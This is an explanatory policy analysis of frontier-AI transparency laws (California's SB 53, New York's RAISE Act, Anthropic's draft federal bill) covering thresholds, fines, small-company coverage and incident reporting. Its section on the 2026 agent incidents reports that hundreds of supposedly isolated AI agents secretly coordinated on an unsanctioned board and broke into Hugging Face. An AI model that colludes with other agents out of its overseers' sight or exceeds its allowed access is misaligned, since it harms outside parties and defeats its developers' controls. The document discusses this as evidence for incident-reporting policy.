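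The office also compared SB 53 with the European Union's AI Act, under which developers disclose their safety plans privately to a government agency. California's disclosures are less detailed, but anyone can read them, including companies that build products on the models.

Several founders of small AI companies endorsed SB 53. Darius Emrani, whose company Scorecard provides a platform for people building AI agents, said transparency had made self-driving cars safer. Andreas Stuhlmüller, the chief executive of Elicit, said the bill would provide evidence for policy decisions. Steve Newman, who has co-founded eight technology startups, called the bill "reasonable and well-informed". Geoff Ralston, a former president of Y Combinator, also supported transparency requirements, according to TechCrunch's *California lawmaker behind SB 1047 reignites push for mandated AI safety reports*.

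Wiener's office chose most of these quotations, so they aren't evidence of what founders in general thought. But they show that the investors and trade groups opposing the bill did not speak for every startup.

Supporters also see disclosure as a way to act while the evidence is incomplete. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) quoted the International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report warned that early measures based on limited evidence might prove ineffective or unnecessary, but that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared. Disclosure costs less than a ban or a licence and produces some of the missing evidence. Anthropic called it "low-cost, high-impact" in its response to the draft report of Newsom's working group.

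### Exemptions for small companies

The sponsors deny that SB 53 covered small companies by accident or left them to a regulator's discretion. The July 2025 draft would have applied its main duties to any company that used more than 10^26 operations to train a model. The Assembly committee then added a revenue threshold of $100 million "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups", and legislators later raised it to $500 million.

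That draft also let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer. But *SB 53 FAQs*, a supporters' guide to the bill, pointed out that adding developers with fewer resources, or those well behind the frontier, would require new legislation. The signed law gives no agency the power to change the definition.

Amodei said SB 53 struck a good balance partly because it distinguished between large and small companies. He told KQED, in *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, that Anthropic did not want to hold back competitors, or even to face that accusation. Opponents often accuse large laboratories of backing regulation to hold off rivals.

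In New York, Brianna January of the Chamber of Progress called the RAISE Act "an eviction notice for New York's 9,000 AI startups". Mowshowitz replied that none of the 9,000 would have to do anything. That was true of ordinary startups, but a few smaller companies might eventually have come close to the act's thresholds. He cited a forecast from OpenAI's o3-pro model that about six companies besides the leading laboratories would spend over $5 million distilling a frontier model by 2029.

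SB 53 also sets up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would give startups and researchers access to expensive hardware. The sponsors promoted CalCompute as part of the bill, but the cluster depends on funding from the legislature.

### Fines too small to matter

Supporters argue that the fines are, if anything, too low. California's maximum penalty is $1 million, which a company with $30 billion in annual revenue takes in about every 18 minutes. If finishing a transparency report would delay a release by a week and cost the company $50 million in sales, the fine alone would not be enough reason to wait.

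Mowshowitz had a similar complaint about the RAISE Act as passed, although its maximum penalties were much higher, at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The penalties did not rise with the damage, so the fine would be a minor concern for a company whose model caused billions of dollars in losses.

The opponents' worry about small companies and the supporters' worry about large ones can both be valid, because a flat maximum fine is a larger share of revenue for a smaller company. A $1 million fine would be 2.5% of annual revenue for the laboratory described earlier with $40 million in revenue, but about 0.003% for the company with $30 billion. Linking the maximum to revenue would address both complaints, whereas lowering it for everyone would make the supporters' problem worse.

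### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking abilities broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack in August. Its report, "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...", found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

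Supporters of mandatory reporting quickly took up the case. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (thezvi) that any reasonable person would accept that a company should have to report such an attack. Lau and colleagues note that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, called for mandatory incident reporting in November, and that Democrats and outside groups want Congress to investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents.

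The attack is good evidence that a developer can lose control of its agents and that outsiders can suffer as a result. It is weaker evidence for the state laws as enacted, because SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report it. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, which rules out three of the four kinds of critical safety incident. The fourth would apply only if the agents had used deception to defeat OpenAI's controls, in a way that showed materially higher catastrophic risk. Secret messages between supposedly isolated agents might qualify, but a company could argue otherwise.

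Earlier drafts would have covered the attack more clearly. The July 2025 version of SB 53 covered a loss of control that damaged property, while the signed law requires death or injury. The RAISE Act as passed covered models acting without a user's request and critical failures of a developer's controls, if either gave demonstrable evidence of increased risk. That text would probably have required OpenAI to report the attack within 72 hours. Companies had sought the narrower definitions, which leave out much of what supporters now want reported.

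Another problem is that SB 53's reporting deadline runs from the developer's discovery of an incident, so it cannot help while the developer has not noticed what its agents are doing. According to OpenAI's August "OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report" and press coverage of it, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. If the attack did qualify under SB 53, OpenAI would have had 15 days from that discovery, until 4 August, to report it.

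Supporters also cite an incident that the Australian government was told about late. That is an argument for international reporting rules, since the California and New York laws require reports to state offices and don't entitle foreign governments to be told about incidents.

Neither case provides much evidence about small companies. OpenAI is far above every threshold in these laws, and SB 53 already applied to it when the Hugging Face attack happened.

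### Supporters who wanted more

Many supporters accepted SB 53 as a compromise. Anthropic wanted developers to give more detail about their tests and wanted regulators to be able to update the rules. It also warned that the threshold of 10^26 operations might miss some powerful models. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the final amendments made further concessions, removing contractors from the whistleblower protections. Mowshowitz strongly supported the RAISE Act, even in its stricter form, but called it "insufficient on its own".

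Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, opposed copying California's law nationwide. Its *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) quoted the report of Governor Newsom's own working group, which had concluded that "transparency alone is insufficient".

By June 2026, Amodei had come to agree that transparency laws and similar measures were "not enough", and his *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed regulating frontier models more like aeroplanes. Qualified third parties would test each model for cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block models that posed unacceptable risks. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and Senator Bernie Sanders have gone further by proposing a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*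 (2026).

### Anthropic's leaked bill

In October 2026, Anthropic's attempt to turn its proposals into federal law set it against many of its allies. Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). The draft combined disclosure duties like California's with regular reviews by independent evaluators. Anthropic based it on a framework from June. That framework would cover a developer of very large models only if it had more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

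Critics objected that the bill would in return preempt the California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier AI, while making it hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model. The Commerce Department would have to convince a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, noted that the court would give no deference to the department or the evaluators. The court would also have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public.

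In comments reproduced in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. It also appeared to stop states from suspending models to prevent a catastrophe. He concluded that the bill would leave people less protected than existing law does. Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's Assembly sponsor, argued that the draft fell short of the standard in Anthropic's own June framework, which said Congress should not preempt state law without a federal regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures.

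Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft bill "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier laboratories had offered, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act in important ways. It had no licensing for evaluators, so he expected them to compete by offering developers the cheapest and least demanding audits. He saw a case for limiting the government's power to stop a model if one feared that a president might abuse it. Anthropic had some reason for that fear, since the US government had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

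Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the harm thresholds came from California law and that courts should apply a meaningful standard before halting a model. He promised to revise the preemption wording. He also said the draft required developers to report when a model broke containment and gained access to outside systems. If so, Mowshowitz was wrong to write that the Hugging Face attack would trigger nothing under the bill, because OpenAI would have had to report it even though it fell short of the threshold for blocking a model.

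In his November essay, Amodei moved closer to the critics by asking for a federal minimum that would let states pass stricter rules. Trahan had proposed the same change to the FRONTIER Act eleven days earlier. According to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues, her new version would also expand incident reporting, but Obernolte, her Republican co-author, had not yet agreed to the changes.

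### Does disclosure reduce risk?

A developer could publish a weak framework, follow it exactly and release a dangerous model without breaking SB 53. Making promises enforceable may encourage developers to promise less. Americans for Responsible Innovation quoted the working group's warning about tobacco companies, which distorted public understanding despite the available evidence. AI developers also write their own risk assessments, and few outsiders can check them.

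Mowshowitz replies that a developer may publish a plan to run no tests, but might regret it when people notice. Customers could go elsewhere, and legislators could cite the plan when arguing for stricter rules. SB 53 also makes distortion riskier than it was for the tobacco companies, because it penalises materially false statements and protects employees who report violations. This reply works only if somebody reads the documents and has the power to act on them.

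Amodei argues that disclosure could supply the evidence for more precise rules later. In 2023 and 2024, he says, nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so detailed safety rules might have imposed pointless work while missing the real dangers. However, his main example of the evidence that changed the debate is the hacking ability of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, rather than anything a developer filed under a state law.

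Emrani offered no data for his claim about self-driving cars, and SB 53 has been in force for less than a year. Catastrophes on the scale it defines are so rare that several years without one would be little evidence that the law had worked. A better early test would be whether developers, their customers or legislators do anything differently because of the developers' reports.

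## Which small developers the laws reach

After New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark wrote that its fines for technical violations were "a real risk to smaller companies". Alex Bores, who sponsored the act in the Assembly, replied that it covered only "a very small, highly-resourced group". Bores was right that the group was highly resourced, but a company can spend heavily on computing and still have few staff and almost no sales. New York has since replaced the act's text, so whether it reaches small companies now depends on definitions that the state shares with California.

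### Duties below $500 million in revenue

Under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, a company has duties only if its training makes it a frontier developer. For those that qualify, the column of the table that applies depends on revenue.

| Duty | Frontier developer with $500 million or less | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency report at each release | Basic facts | Basic facts and summaries of risk assessments |
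| Critical safety incident reports | Yes | Yes |
| No materially false or misleading statements | About catastrophic risk | Also about following its own framework |
| Whistleblower protection (California only) | No retaliation, and notice of rights | Also an anonymous internal channel |
| Frontier AI framework | No | Yes |
| Regular summaries of risk from internal use | No | Yes |
| Disclosure statement and share of the office's costs (New York only) | No | Yes |

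The lease-checking startup and the mid-sized company described earlier can stop at the first step. The laboratory with 150 employees and $40 million in revenue has to go on to the second step, which puts it in the table's middle column.

The laboratory's transparency report would contain only basic facts that anyone launching a product already knows. The laboratory has to write the report only when it deploys the model, which the text in AGORA defines as making the model available to a third party for purposes other than mainly development or testing. A laboratory that trains a frontier model and keeps it in-house doesn't have to write one.

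California's whistleblower rules probably impose the heaviest duty on a company of this size. The company must tell the employees who handle critical safety risks about their rights, either with a permanent workplace notice or in writing every year. It may not sign contracts that stop them from reporting dangers. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and the court can make the company pay the employee's legal fees. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Such a lawsuit is a real risk for a 150-person company, even though the civil penalty clauses in both states apply only to large frontier developers.

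A frontier developer with $300 million in revenue would have counted as large under SB 53's earlier $100 million threshold, but does not under the signed law. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded that late amendments excluded general-purpose models below the computing threshold.

### Whose revenue counts

The affiliate rule could put a laboratory with few sales of its own in the upper tier. The law firm Steptoe warned that affiliates could include major investors, but a venture fund with a 15% stake and one board seat would not normally have the control the rule requires.

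A majority owner is different, because the rule also counts the revenue of other companies under the same control. Suppose an investment group controls the laboratory and nine software companies, each with $60 million in revenue. With the laboratory's own $40 million, the total is $580 million, so the laboratory is a large frontier developer. Neither act defines control, which leaves some doubt about whether minority shareholders with special voting rights have it.

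The revenue can come from any business, including one unrelated to AI. The test also appears to count the previous year's revenue of the company's current affiliates. If a technology giant bought a small laboratory in March, the laboratory would count as large from that day.

### Whose computing power counts

It is harder to tell whether the laws reach a startup that fine-tunes a large open model. Both states count the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" toward a model's computing power. Suppose a startup downloads an open model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, then fine-tunes it with another 10^22. The resulting model is above the threshold, but the startup's own share is only a ten-thousandth of that threshold.

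The better reading is that a startup that fine-tunes another company's model is exempt, because a developer must itself have used, or intend to use, the threshold amount of computing power. One could argue that the startup has trained a frontier model, because the total includes the other company's training run. A National Law Review guide to the amended RAISE Act advises that fine-tuning requires "closer assessment" than buying an AI product, so a cautious startup might pay a lawyer to confirm its exemption.

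Even heavy fine-tuning usually falls well short of the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, looked at three model families that developers had fine-tuned with less than 10% of the original training compute. They estimated that fine-tuning must use at least 14.4% of the original compute to produce a statistically significant gain in general performance, of about 2%. They proposed counting fine-tuning towards a legal threshold once it exceeds 15%.

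For the open model in the example, 15% would be 3 × 10^25 operations. SB 1047 would have covered a company that did this much fine-tuning if it also spent more than $10 million on it, but SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act do not cover it. But this exemption depends on the size of the original model. If future open models take 10^27 operations to train, a company that fine-tunes one with 15% of that amount will use 1.5 × 10^26 and become a frontier developer.

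A mid-sized company that trains its own models has to be more careful, because it does all the training itself. If it uses 7 × 10^25 operations for a model's initial training and later adds 4 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26. That makes the company a frontier developer, even though neither stage exceeded the threshold on its own.

New York's amended act also has a loosely drafted sentence that might worry startups running open models on their own servers. It provides for action against "any person" who operates a "large frontier model" in the state without a current disclosure statement, but the act never defines "large frontier model". However, the New York State Senate text refers to a disclosure "as required by this section", and the section requires one only from large frontier developers.

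### The RAISE Act as passed

The June 2025 version had one tier, and a company had to meet two conditions to fall into it. The New York State Senate text defined a "large developer" as a person that "has trained at least one frontier model" and has spent "over one hundred million dollars in compute costs in aggregate in training frontier models". A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act* (2026) also treats both conditions as required. "Compute cost" meant the cost of "compute used in the final training run of a model", at average American cloud prices when training began, so salaries, data, failed runs and early experiments did not count.

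A company that trained an ordinary frontier model met both conditions at once, because such a model had to cost more than $100 million in computing. Adding up spending over several years mattered only for a company whose frontier models were all distilled from larger ones. If each cost $6 million, the company would become a large developer with its 17th model, when its total spending reached $102 million.

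American Innovators Network told New Yorkers that the threshold covered costs over a company's lifetime, including "all of the research a company devotes to building it". The group was right that the text set no time limit, but wrong to include research, because only final training runs counted. Its conclusion that every startup would eventually be covered does not follow. A company that spends $20 million a year on models below 10^26 operations will have spent $200 million after ten years, but none of that counts unless one of the models is distilled from a frontier model.

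The claim about research fits the bill's first version slightly better. The New York State Senate text introduced in March 2025 defined compute cost as the cost of computing used "in training a model", without limiting it to the final run, but it counted only computing for frontier models. On its campaign page, the network urged Governor Hochul to veto the act, so it was describing the version that had passed.

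The network also warned that the law applied to distilled models costing only $5 million. The law did cover such models, but the warning was misleading about which companies had duties, since one such model alone would not have triggered any. The AI Alliance made a clearer error on its campaign page, stating that the act obligated developers who spent more than $5 million on a frontier model or a model distilled from one. It later criticised the act on the same page for covering only large developers.

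Appenzeller's objections about merging companies and open models have similar problems. Two companies that had each spent $55 million could reach $100 million by merging only if they had spent the money on distilled frontier models, because neither could have trained an ordinary frontier model for $55 million. A startup that fine-tuned an open model would count only its own spending, so it would not need to know what the original model cost to train. A startup that distilled a larger model would need to know whether that model was a frontier model, which its owner might not have published, but this would make no difference until the startup had spent $100 million.

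Bores described the text more accurately. In his reply to Clark, he said it applied to companies "spending over $100M on compute for the final training runs of frontier models". This is close to the definition, but "spending" could suggest a current or yearly figure, and the total covered a company's whole history. In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom*, he later described the same group as companies spending over $100 million "to train the most capable models". This left out companies that might reach the threshold with distilled models, which are smaller than the models they learn from.

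A company could become a large developer without training a model only by buying all the intellectual property rights in a frontier model, with the seller keeping none. The buyer then took on the seller's duties. A small company that merely paid to use a frontier model did not become a large developer.

The passed text reached some companies with little revenue. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* gave the example of Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory run by OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, that was thought to be doing large training runs without earning any revenue. If one of its models had met both the 10^26 and $100 million tests, the whole act would have applied to it.

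Keeping the model private might not have helped, because the text as passed counted a developer's own use of a model as deployment, except for purposes such as training and evaluation. If the laboratory had used its model to write software for other projects, it would first have had to publish a safety protocol. The amendments made a large difference to a company like this by removing the need for a protocol.

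### How many companies have crossed the lines

Developers rarely publish their training compute, and no public register lists those that exceed 10^26 operations, so the best available figures are estimates. Brookings put the number of companies under SB 53 at about five to eight, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. But it also said that no current model met the threshold and that the threshold was several orders of magnitude above existing training runs. By that account, SB 53 would have covered these companies only if they had already begun training much larger models.

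The estimate of five to eight companies is more plausible than the claim about models. Using Epoch AI's database, Pistillo and Villalobos found no known model above 10^26 operations at the end of 2024, but about 20 above 10^25, so the leading developers were within about a factor of ten of 10^26. Epoch AI has since estimated that xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, both released in 2025, exceeded 10^26.

The five companies that Brookings named, plus xAI, make six likely frontier developers. Nvidia and ByteDance are also candidates because Epoch AI lists them among developers with enough hardware for large-scale training, though they may not have used it for a model of this size. All eight have revenue above $500 million when affiliates are included. xAI's total includes revenue from the social network X, which belongs to the same group.

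More developers have probably crossed the threshold since. At the growth rate Ramaswamy cited, a developer at 10^25 operations at the end of 2024 would have reached 10^26 by about August 2026. But many companies will have grown more slowly, and several of those 20 models came from the same few developers. A reasonable guess is that there will be six to fifteen frontier developers at the end of 2026, nearly all of them large. The lower tier would then contain perhaps a handful of well-funded laboratories, and Safe Superintelligence is the most obvious candidate.

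New York's Department of Financial Services has told large frontier developers operating in the state to register by 1 January 2027, which will give the state better information about the upper tier. Developers in the lower tier do not have to register, so they will remain harder to count.

### Cheaper computing and growing companies

The number of companies covered may rise even if nobody changes the law. Epoch AI concluded that rules based on training compute will either cover many models or need higher thresholds over time. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warned that cheaper, faster computing and continued investment could bring more developers under SB 53.

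American Innovators Network made a similar prediction about the RAISE Act as passed, but falling prices would have taken models out of that version's scope. If 10^18 operations cost $1, a model that takes 10^26 operations costs $100 million to train. If the price halves, the same model costs $50 million, which is too little for it to count as a frontier model under the passed act. It still counts under the amended act, which has no minimum training cost, and more companies can afford to train one.

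The amendment that spared low-revenue laboratories the heavier duties therefore made the lower tier more sensitive to falling prices. The American Innovators Network's *AIN Statement on RAISE Act* nonetheless welcomed Hochul's changes for recognising "the unique needs of Little Tech". That makes sense if the network cared most about the heavier duties, because a newly covered startup would owe only the basic ones.

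The annual review in California could also keep the lower tier small. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to aim the definition of a frontier developer at companies "who are themselves at the frontier" and to consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply to it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the final report of Newsom's working group, had recommended this kind of adjustment. It called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advised legislators to be ready to replace the measure as well as the number. But the legislature might not act on the department's recommendation in time for a startup whose training run starts next month.

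Growing revenue can bring heavier duties more suddenly. A frontier developer whose yearly sales pass $500 million in October has less than three months before it becomes large on 1 January. By then it must have published a framework and be ready to follow it, and neither act provides a grace period. A company that size can afford to prepare and can usually see from its accounts that it is nearing the threshold. It might also have a reason to delay a few contracts until January, to keep the year's sales below $500 million.

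### Startups with no duties of their own

Most AI startups are far below these thresholds. According to the AI Alliance, 71% of AI startups in New York City build applications, compared with 66% worldwide. The laws could affect these companies mainly by making the models they rely on more expensive or harder to get.

Developers could raise prices to cover their compliance costs, but each customer would probably pay only slightly more. If a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue from customers spent $5 million a year on compliance, passing on the whole cost would raise its prices by 0.05%. A startup that spends $200,000 a year on the developer's models would pay an extra $100 a year.

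Contract terms are harder to measure. A frontier developer might require customers to report suspicious model behaviour within a day so that it can meet New York's 72-hour deadline. It might also ask them to cover its losses if their use of a model causes harm. The March 2025 version of the RAISE Act would have voided terms that shifted liability under the act to customers in exchange for access to a model. The version that passed dropped this protection, and the amended act does not restore it. The amended act preserves a large frontier developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for a harm.

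A startup with little bargaining power may have to accept terms that shift a developer's liability to it. But under these laws, a developer is mostly liable for its own missing documents and false statements, which a customer will rarely have caused. Broader terms about harm would be useful to a developer even without a safety disclosure law, because injured people can already sue for negligence. Startups would have a stronger case for protection if they could show that contracts became harsher after SB 53 took effect, but the groups that represent them have not published any such contracts.

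Fewer open models would be a greater loss, because startups that adapt free models may not be able to afford paid ones. The AI Alliance predicted that the RAISE Act as passed would narrow the market to "just a few proprietary models". That fear was reasonable when the act banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk, but the amended act has no such ban. It also lets developers that train models with fewer than 10^26 operations publish them without any paperwork, whatever the developers' size or nationality.

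### The contrast with Colorado

Colorado's 2024 AI law covered a much wider range of ordinary businesses. It aimed to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help make important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them or rent them a home. Bommasani and colleagues note that it imposed a duty of care on deployers, the businesses that use these systems, as well as on developers.

The Colorado law covered systems based on what they helped to decide, such as hiring or housing, regardless of computing power. Small businesses routinely make such decisions. A dental practice with 12 employees that used software to rank job applicants could therefore have had legal duties, although the law spared businesses with fewer than 50 employees some of the paperwork.

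The opponents' description of a seven-person company with no lawyer fits this kind of law far better than it fits SB 53 or either version of the RAISE Act. After Hochul signed the RAISE Act, American Innovators Network blurred the difference by complaining of a growing patchwork of state AI rules "for small developers to navigate". A startup that sells hiring software across the country may have to follow several states' discrimination rules, but the frontier laws of California and New York don't apply to it unless it also trains a model on the scale of OpenAI's or Google's.

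## How large a fine the laws allow for a technical violation

In June 2025 Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote that, under the RAISE Act, "multi-million dollar fines could be imposed for minor, technical violations". Alex Bores called this misleading. He said courts typically apply maximum fines only to severe violations, and that it was "scaremongering" to suggest otherwise.

Clark described what the act allowed and Bores described what courts usually do, so both could be right. The text published by the New York State Senate put all the developer's duties in one section and let the attorney general seek up to $10 million for a first violation of any of them. One duty was to publish a safety protocol and send copies to the attorney general and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. A developer that published its protocol but forgot to send the division a copy would have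 faced the same maximum as one that released a model with an unreasonable risk of killing 100 people. The act tied the amount to the severity of the violation and set no minimum, so a sensible court would have fined the forgetful developer very little, though the text did not rule out a large fine.

Clark also wrote that it was unclear whether a company could correct a deficient safety plan before the state took action. The act gave companies no such right. Bores defended the omission, arguing that a right to cure would make enforcement by the attorney general "effectively toothless" and possibly uneven. His argument is strong for incident reports, because a company that reports three weeks late can't undo the delay. It is weaker for documents, because a company can add a missing required paragraph to a published protocol the next day, with little loss to the public. With a right to cure,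 however, some developers might publish a thin protocol and improve it only after receiving a letter from the attorney general.

The two men also disagreed about the 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. Clark thought the deadline was very short and the definition of an incident extremely broad, and he expected companies to report too much and bury the serious cases. Bores answered that financial companies already report cyber incidents within 72 hours, and that the act required only a short initial report. The text supports his second point, since it required little more than "a short and plain statement" of what happened.

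However, a short form doesn't discourage over-reporting, and may encourage it. Suppose a company's lawyers see a 20% chance that a court would count an odd event as a safety incident. Filing a report takes a few hours, and not filing risks a fine of up to $10 million, so the company will file. The later amendments reduced this problem by narrowing the definition of a safety incident and lowering the maximum fine, but in a doubtful case a company still has less to lose by filing.

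### From a share of computing costs to a fixed maximum

SB 1047's largest fines were up to 10% of computing cost for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. The final text reserved those fines for violations that harmed people or property, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety, so they would not have applied to a late filing that harmed nobody.

New York's RAISE Act, as introduced, used the same method with lower percentages. According to Rinehart, it allowed fines of up to 5% of computing costs for a first violation and 15% for later ones, or $5 million to $15 million. Those dollar amounts are correct for a model with $100 million in computing costs, the minimum under the bill's main definition. For a model with $1 billion in computing costs, the maximum would have been $50 million for a first violation and $150 million for later ones.

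By the time the act passed, legislators had replaced the percentages with fixed maximums of $10 million and $30 million. The maximums are the same under both methods for a model that cost $200 million. For a $110 million model, the change raised the maximum for a first violation from $5.5 million to $10 million. For a $1 billion model, it cut the maximum from $50 million to $10 million. New York had therefore raised the maximum fines for the smallest developers its bill covered and lowered them for the largest well before Clark complained about smaller companies.

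The March 2026 amendment reduced both figures by 90%, to $1 million and $3 million. An article in the New York Law Journal (2025) called the new amounts "modest" and reported that Governor Hochul had pressed for lower penalties. The sponsors' announcement, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, said the law "increases fines to $3 million dollars for repeat violations", but this is an increase only in comparison with California's law.

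Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*, a copy of the clause now on the books, lists the failures for which the attorney general can seek these fines. They apply when a large frontier developer:

- fails to publish or submit a required document that complies with the act;
- makes a false or misleading statement that the act forbids;
- fails to report a critical safety incident;
- breaks its own frontier AI framework.

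California's clause covers the same failures by the same class of company. According to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, even for repeat offenders.

A frontier developer with revenue below $500 million still has the basic duties, but neither of these clauses lets the state fine it for neglecting them. It could face claims under other laws, which the New York act leaves in place, according to the National Law Review guide. For example, investors could sue the company for fraud if it lied to them about its model's risks.

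Some legal commentary overstates the fines. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes New York's fines as "starting at $1 million for an initial violation", but $1 million is the most the statute allows for a first violation.

New York also has a much smaller fine for large frontier developers that fail to file a required disclosure statement or put false information in it. The new office in the Department of Financial Services can charge $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid share of the office's running costs, but only after notice and a hearing, according to Morrison Foerster. A company that registered 31 days late could be fined up to $31,000, and it would have to stay unregistered for almost three years to be fined $1 million. When the state opened its registration portal, a spokesperson declined to say how it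 would pursue companies that do not register, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027, as does New York's act. The Paypers describes similar duties and a requirement for independent safety audits, but gives no maximum fine. The audit requirement, which California and New York do not have, adds another way to break the law.

The table shows how each New York and California clause applies to the laboratory described earlier, which has 150 employees, $40 million in revenue and a model that cost $300 million in computing. The laboratory is assumed to have no affiliates.

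| Law or bill | Maximum for a first violation | Maximum for later violations | Maximum first fine for the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10% of the model's computing cost | 30% | $30 million, but only if the violation did harm or posed an imminent threat |
| RAISE Act as introduced | 5% of computing cost | 15% | $15 million |
| RAISE Act as passed | $10 million | $30 million | $10 million |
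| RAISE Act as amended | $1 million | $3 million | None |
| SB 53 | $1 million | $1 million | None |
| RAISE Act 2.0 (proposed) | $1 million a day | $3 million a day | $1 million a day, if it spent over $1 billion on its models in three years |

### What keeps a fine below the maximum

Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. This is explicit in California's clause, and New York's act rules out private lawsuits over violations. This protects companies from private lawyers who search for small errors and sue over each one, a common danger of technical rules. An attorney general has limited staff and must persuade a court that the violation deserves a fine.

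In both states, the fine must depend on the severity of the violation. The clauses do not mention the company's size, profits or ability to pay. A court that wanted to fine a struggling company less would have to treat those facts as part of severity or rely on the US Constitution's ban on excessive fines.

The laws only partly protect companies that make honest mistakes. SB 53's good-faith exemption applies only to false or misleading statements, and the RAISE Act as passed penalised such statements only if the developer made them "knowingly". Suppose a company reports an incident on day 17 because the employee responsible was in hospital and nobody else knew the deadline. California's exemption would not cover the late report, even though the company acted in good faith. Gluck notes that neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act has a safe harbour, a rule that shields a company from penalties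 if it meets certain conditions. Any penalty would therefore depend on whether the attorney general sued and whether the court thought the delay trivial.

In *New York's RAISE Act*, a critique for the law firm BurgherGray, John Eden wrote that investigating a complex incident could take weeks, but the act required companies to report within 72 hours. A company that reported on time might get the facts wrong and be accused of inaccuracy, but it would miss the deadline if it waited for the facts. Eden added that the act did not appear to protect honest preliminary reports that a company later corrected.

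The amended act partly solves this. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that a developer may submit an amended report if it learns more after the first one. The text of *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1422* on Public.Law keeps the report short, adding only the question of whether the event involved internal use of the model. A company can write "we do not yet know how the model gained access" and fill in the answer later. But the right to amend does not guarantee immunity for errors in the first version, so a cautious lawyer will still keep that version vague.

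### Counting violations

The maximum fines apply per violation, but the penalty clauses do not specify how to count violations. This matters more for technical violations than for disasters because paperwork errors tend to repeat.

Suppose a large frontier developer releases four models in a year and uses the same template for each transparency report. The template leaves out the languages the model supports, which both California and New York require the reports to list. A court could treat this as one violation, with a maximum fine of $1 million in each state. It could also count each report as a separate violation. The maximum would then be $4 million in California and $10 million in New York, with New York's total consisting of $1 million for the first report and $3 million for each of the other three.

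New York's higher figure applies only if the second, third and fourth reports count as "subsequent" violations even though nobody told the company about the first. The clause could also mean that the $3 million maximum applies only after a court has penalised an earlier violation, which seems fairer to a company that did not know about its mistake.

An aggressive attorney general might argue that each day without a required document is a separate violation. If a framework were missing for 30 days, this reading would raise the maximum fine to $30 million in California and $88 million in New York. The argument would probably fail in New York because the law's section on disclosure statements sets a fine of $1,000 a day, which suggests that legislators specify a daily fine when they want one. California's penalty clause has no daily rate for comparison, but a court there would have little reason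 to read one into it.

Neither state's penalty clause gives companies a right to cure, meaning a right to fix a violation before being sued. An attorney general can still ask a company to fix a document before suing, which would be the obvious course for a missing list of languages. Clark's original complaint was that companies can't insist on this, and that part of his criticism still applies to the amended act, although the maximum fine for a first violation is now a tenth of what it was.

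### A late report at three sizes of company

A company with slightly more than $500 million in yearly revenue is about the smallest that either state can now fine. If it reports a critical safety incident ten days after discovering it, the report is on time in California but late in New York, where the maximum fine is $1 million. That is 0.2% of the company's yearly revenue, or less than one day's sales. If it waits 20 days, it misses both deadlines and faces up to $2 million in fines, or 0.4%. A second late report in New York could bring a fine of up to $3 million, or 0.6%.

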